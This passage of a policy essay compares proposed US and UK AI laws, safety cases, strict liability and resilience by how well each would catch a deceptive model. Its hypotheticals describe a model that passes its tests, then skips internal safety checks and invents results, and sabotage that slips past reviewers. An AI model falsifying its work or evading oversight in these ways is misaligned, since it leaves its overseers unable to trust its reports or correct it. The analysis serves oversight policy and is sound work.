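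Andrew Freedman of Fathom, a group that promotes independent verification, argues that fixed rules would go out of date, while competing verifiers who answer for real-world results could adapt. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan quotes him in *What They're Saying*, among other endorsements. His argument is good where bad results appear quickly, but if serious deception is rare and hidden, a careless verifier could keep its clients and reputation for years.

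### The MONITOR Act

Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. The bill would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, with checks by independent verification organisations. Hashim and colleagues say this would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach. A statute could also let companies know which models need approval, which the administration's secret framework does not.

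When the evidence about a model is unclear, an approval requirement lets officials keep it off the market until the developer provides better evidence. Officials with only an emergency power cannot intervene in such a case.

The decision still depends on how accurate the tests are. Suppose developers submit 400 models over several years, of which 20 are seriously deceptive. The tests catch half of the deceptive models and wrongly fail 5% of the honest ones. Officials would refuse 29 models, 19 of them honest, and approve 10 deceptive ones. That would halve the number of deceptive models on the market, which may be worthwhile, but about two-thirds of the refusals would be mistakes. Customers might also trust an approved model more than they should.

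A requirement that begins at release does not by itself stop a company from using the model internally. Schiff (2026), in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, called "truly independent monitors" inside AI companies one of the most promising suggestions and wanted the law to require them everywhere. Such monitors could watch a model at work before anyone applied to release it.

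### The SAFE AI Act

The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators in that position. Representatives Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican, published an outline on 19 November and then a discussion draft. The evaluators would test models before internal use and before release. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block the release of any that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Jacobs called the proposal "a floor – not a ceiling" for state law in the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

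The draft lets officials decide what the standards require. This gives them the clear authority that American courts now look for, and lets them revise a standard when the science changes. Officials would also have to set an acceptable limit for deception, which researchers have not yet agreed on.

The most unusual provision would let the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which evaluates models, require companies to set and obey limits on how fast capabilities grow or on the resources that go into new models. CAISI could also require "specified levels of meaningful human oversight". Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect allow CAISI to ban fully automated AI research.

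Limits on resources would be much easier to enforce than limits on capabilities. An inspector can count chips and hours, but an estimate of capability growth depends on which measurements the inspector accepts, and METR's estimates for Anthropic varied widely. If the law capped capability growth at twice its earlier pace, the company and the regulator could disagree about whether the company had complied, and each could cite a reasonable analysis.

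Auditors can measure the amount of human oversight more easily than its quality. For example, CAISI could require Anthropic's staff to examine 1,000 flagged transcripts a week instead of about 50. An auditor could confirm that the staff had opened the transcripts, but would find it harder to confirm that they had understood them.

Two narrower bills would mostly gather information. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill would have officials report test results to Congress, including any "scheming behaviors", according to the text on congress.wiki. The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act would direct CAISI to track how AI systems research and develop their successors, according to the Office of Rep. Whitesides. Either provision could help officials choose sensible limits later, but neither would stop a model.

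### Anthropic's draft and Amodei's plan

Politico published Anthropic's confidential draft bill on 16 October 2026. The draft would let the government block a model only if the risk was foreseeable and imminent, and involved more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion of damage. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that the Commerce Department would have to make its case in a federal court and that no other agency could suspend a model.

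The court would decide "without deference" to the department or to independent evaluators. It would have to consider how an order would harm the developer, users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the draft did not tell the court to consider the harm of leaving the model in use. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) also criticised the rules for evaluators, which would let them certify themselves and never allow the department to set their standards. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI predicted that evaluators would compete to offer the cheapest and least demanding audits. Hashim did consider the draft better than the July FRONTIER Act on company security, containment failures and automated AI research.

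Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that the draft did not include everything the company wanted. He wrote that the thresholds came from California law and that it was "probably time to re-evaluate" them. He agreed that the standard of proof must not be so high that officials could never use the power. He also promised to revise the wording on state law so that states would keep a role in setting standards for evaluators and in regulating a laboratory's ability to shut down a model. He compared the court procedure to the one for urgent dangers in workplaces. Mowshowitz (2026) answered in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* that mistakes with frontier AI may be impossible to undo, so officials should be able to stop a model first and argue about it afterwards.

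Anthropic had reason to fear abuse of such a power after the export-control letter of June 2026. But the July FRONTIER Act offers a better safeguard than requiring a trial before any order. Under the bill, a provisional order could take effect quickly, the Secretary would then have to justify it, and it would expire unless renewed.

Amodei's November 2026 essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, went further than the company's draft. He proposed mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside laboratories and a government power to block risky training. He opposes a general pause but proposed a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next one.

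The wait is useful because it does not depend on a test that the model might recognise, but a law that required the wait without the checking would mainly delay the next model. Suppose a model falsifies one in every 10,000 pieces of real work, and evaluators check a random sample thoroughly for 13 weeks. If they check 50 pieces a week, they have about a 6% chance of finding a falsified one. If they check 1,000 a week, the chance is about 73%.

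### A British duty to prevent harm

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee treats these powers as parts of one system. It lists ten gaps, the first being the lack of definitions for acceptable harms and risk thresholds. Five concern evidence: access to models, independent verification, proof of safety before release, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. The others are weak controls on internal use and training, no power to halt deployment, too few safeguards for irreversible releases, and inadequate ways for victims to get compensation.

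The committee says five approaches may be needed together: targeted rules for known risks, a statutory duty on AI developers to prevent harm, a framework of digital rights, criminal penalties for misusing models, and an international convention. It also wants a government that answers to Parliament to decide what level of risk is acceptable, rather than leaving that decision to developers, as SB 53 does.

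A duty to prevent harm could cover kinds of deception that legislators had not anticipated. One model is British workplace law, which requires employers to protect people so far as is "reasonably practicable". An employer facing prosecution must prove that it could not reasonably have done more. If Parliament applied the same rule to AI, a developer would have to explain why it had not rerun its agent's safety checks, and the prosecutor would not have to prove what the agent was trying to do. However, courts judge what is reasonable partly by what is known and customary in an industry, so a careless developer may look normal if every developer checks too little. This is one reason to define acceptable risks at the same time as the duty.

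### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Britain required one for every offshore oil and gas installation after a fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. The operator must identify what could go wrong and show why its precautions are sufficient. A regulator who finds a serious flaw in the argument can refuse to accept it.

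*Safety Cases*, by Joshua Clymer and colleagues (2024), applies the method to advanced AI and describes four kinds of argument. The developer can argue that a model cannot cause a disaster, that controls would stop it if it tried, that it is trustworthy enough not to try, or, for very advanced systems, that credible AI advisers judge it safe.

The argument from control is the most useful for an agent that may be deceptive. The developer assumes that the agent will try to mislead people, and so does not have to prove that it is honest. Suppose sabotaging a training run takes three changes, and reviewers catch each one 80% of the time. If the reviewers' failures are independent, the chance that all three changes slip through is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%. But if a trick that gets one change past the reviewers also works for the other two, the chance could be close to 20%. In a good safety case,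 the developer would have to state which of these assumptions they are making and give evidence for it.

Somebody still has to measure how often the reviewers fail, but this approach makes the developer responsible for missing evidence. If nobody knows how well the reviewers perform, the developer's argument is incomplete and the regulator can reject it. The EU's Code of Practice already comes close, since a signatory must justify to the AI Office why it considers the remaining risks acceptable.

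Safety cases can also become a formality. In *The Nimrod Review* (2009), Charles Haddon-Cave examined the loss of a Royal Air Force aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. The aircraft had a safety case, but the people who prepared it missed serious dangers because they had assumed that its long service record meant it was safe anyway. A developer whose models have never caused a disaster could easily make the same assumption.

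### Strict liability

In an ordinary negligence claim, the victim has to show that the defendant failed to take reasonable care. Under strict liability, a victim would have to prove that the model caused the harm, but not that the developer should have tested it differently or that the model meant to deceive anyone. In principle, this gives the developer a reason to buy every safeguard that costs less than the harm it prevents, including safeguards that officials don't know about.

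The SAFE AI draft would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. An agent that broke into another company to cheat on a test would be a clear example. An agent that carried out a criminal's instructions would be harder to classify, because at least the user intended the result. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive covers software in products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It also requires no proof of carelessness, but the victim normally has to show that the product was defective.

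Liability works less well for disasters. Suppose a safeguard costs $50 million a year and reduces the yearly chance of a $100 billion accident by one in a thousand. Society gains from the safeguard because it prevents an average of $100 million of harm a year. But a developer worth $20 billion can pay at most $20 billion in damages, so the safeguard saves the developer an average of only $20 million a year, and the developer has no financial reason to buy it. Compulsory insurance would help up to the amount insurers were willing to cover.

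Gabriel Weil, in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), proposes punitive damages for smaller accidents that reveal a risk of much larger ones. A company might then pay far more than the cost of repairing one hacked server if the same behaviour could have disabled a hospital network. It would thus pay for some of the larger risk while it still had the money. However, a judge would have to estimate that risk with the same lack of evidence that a regulator faces.

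### A model that passes its tests and deceives its developer

Suppose a very large American developer tests a new model that behaves honestly in every test. The company then uses it internally to run safety checks on the next model. In 2% of these jobs, it skips the checks and invents plausible results.

Testing before internal use, as in the SAFE AI draft, would not stop this model, because it passes the tests. An approval requirement would have no effect yet, because nobody has applied to release anything. A safety case based on the test results would fail for the same reason as the tests. One based on control might succeed, because the developer would have to explain what would happen if the model's reports were false. The obvious precaution is to have someone else repeat a sample of the checks.

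Evaluators who work inside the company could insist on that precaution or do the work themselves. If they repeated 200 randomly chosen checks, they would have about a 98% chance of finding at least one invented result. The model's ability to recognise tests would not help it, provided it could not predict which of its real jobs they would repeat. Evaluators under the SAFE AI Act or Amodei's plan could do this. A FRONTIER verifier with access to the company's records could too, if its contract and budget allowed for more than reading them. Evaluators under Anthropic's draft could as well, but they would have less incentive to look hard if the developer could replace them with a cheaper firm.

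Once an engineer or evaluator finds the false results, the proposals differ more sharply. The July FRONTIER text would probably require a report, because the model deceived its developer outside an evaluation and undermined a safety control, although the company could still dispute the increase in catastrophic risk. The Secretary could suspend internal use only after finding that a catastrophe was imminent, and a 2% rate of false reports would hardly prove that. Under Anthropic's draft, the department would have to prove much the same thing to a court. Under the SAFE AI Act, CAISI could require closer human oversight, which would fit the evidence far better than a complete ban. Under the British committee's approach, officials would receive a report and could restrict the model's deployment if Parliament wrote the power to cover use inside a company. Strict liability would give nobody a claim,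 because no outsider has suffered a loss.

If nobody finds the false results, the company may release the next model with a fault that the skipped checks would have revealed. Suppose that model does $300 million of damage to another firm, which is below the $1 billion threshold in the FRONTIER Act and in Anthropic's draft. Strict liability would then apply, but the injured firm would have to trace the damage to the model, and the records that could explain the fault include the invented test results.

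### Evaluators and the influence of companies

Every proposal that might catch this model needs people who can repeat its work and understand the results, and they are already scarce. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* makes a related complaint about the July bill, which relied on a new Commerce Department office to license verifiers and receive reports. The bill would also have required Congress's auditors to report every year on the verification market and its independence from the industry. Those reports might reveal a shortage but would not end it.

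The best argument for the SAFE AI approach is that government evaluators would not depend on a developer for their next contract. They would still depend on officials, however, and a president who was hostile to one company or friendly to another could affect which model was inspected most closely. Published standards and a right of appeal would reduce that danger for both private and public evaluators.

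David Sacks, the former White House adviser, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026). The accusation is that leading companies ask for rules they can afford and smaller rivals cannot. A $20 million audit would take 2% of a $1 billion development budget but 0.2% of a $10 billion one. The FRONTIER Act's size tiers address much of this objection by placing the most expensive duties on the largest developers.

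Capture can also mean that companies weaken the content of a rule. Anthropic's draft is better evidence for this concern than the company's support for regulation is, because the draft would have let developers pay evaluators who had certified themselves. Critics quickly objected in public and the company promised to revise the draft, which suggests that outside scrutiny can limit such influence, at least when someone leaks the text.

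### Open-weight models

Approval requirements and strict liability would both place a heavy burden on developers who publish their weights. Officials can suspend a hosted service that they were wrong to approve, but they cannot recall downloaded copies, so they would have reason to demand more evidence before an open release. Under strict liability, a developer might also have to pay for harm caused by versions that strangers had altered. Few companies could insure against that, and some would stop publishing their weights.

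That would hurt safety as well as competition. Researchers outside the companies use open weights to examine models' internals, retrain copies and look for signs of deception. The rule also might not greatly reduce the number of dangerous open models, because Chinese developers publish many of them and Western businesses could keep using them. The British committee notes that open-weight models are easy to adopt and difficult to control after release. A legislature could limit the damage by making developers liable only for harms they could have foreseen when they published, including harm from predictable modifications. But that would bring back part of the argument about reasonable care that strict liability was meant to avoid.

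### A delay of 18 months

Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect 18 months after enactment, although the Secretary would have emergency powers to halt a model almost immediately. Anthropic's use of Claude to lead research grew sharply in six months, so officials could spend those 18 months writing standards for working methods that companies had already abandoned.

Some delay is necessary because CAISI would have to hire evaluators and consult on its rules. The July FRONTIER Act allowed 180 days for three sets of rules, which is faster but might produce worse ones. Congress could partly avoid this trade-off between speed and quality by starting the duties at different times. Companies can report incidents, keep their records and let evaluators into the building without a technical standard, so those duties could begin within weeks. The evaluators' findings would then help officials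 write the standards.

### Societal resilience

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan urge institutional reform and more effort on societal resilience, which they describe as the most neglected defence against AI risks. They call AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but argue that changes in people and organisations will determine how quickly it affects society. They take the automation of AI research seriously without assuming that it will lead to superintelligence.

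Resilience means society can withstand and recover from an attack or accident, whatever its source. A bank can reconcile its accounts with a separate system every night, a hospital can practise working without its computers, and laboratories that sell synthetic DNA can screen orders for dangerous sequences. None of these measures requires defining deception or testing for it. They also protect against open-weight models, foreign models and human criminals, which a rule for American developers may not cover. In the first example of a deceptive agent, nightly reconciliation could have exposed the failed payment repair even if everyone had believed the agent's report.

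At least one frontier developer, OpenAI, also supports this approach. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) lists a government-wide resilience strategy for computing, biological defence and cybersecurity as one of the three main parts of OpenAI's proposed federal framework. The other two are a stronger CAISI and national rules based on state laws, so OpenAI does not present resilience as a replacement for oversight.

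Resilience would do little about the model that invents safety results inside a company, because banks and hospitals cannot see what it is doing. It would limit the damage only if a later model caused harm that people could contain. It also depends on those organisations, which change slowly in Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan's account. A hospital that takes five years to adopt a useful AI system may take as long to prepare for a dangerous one, and unlike the developer, it has no revenue from a new product to pay for the work.
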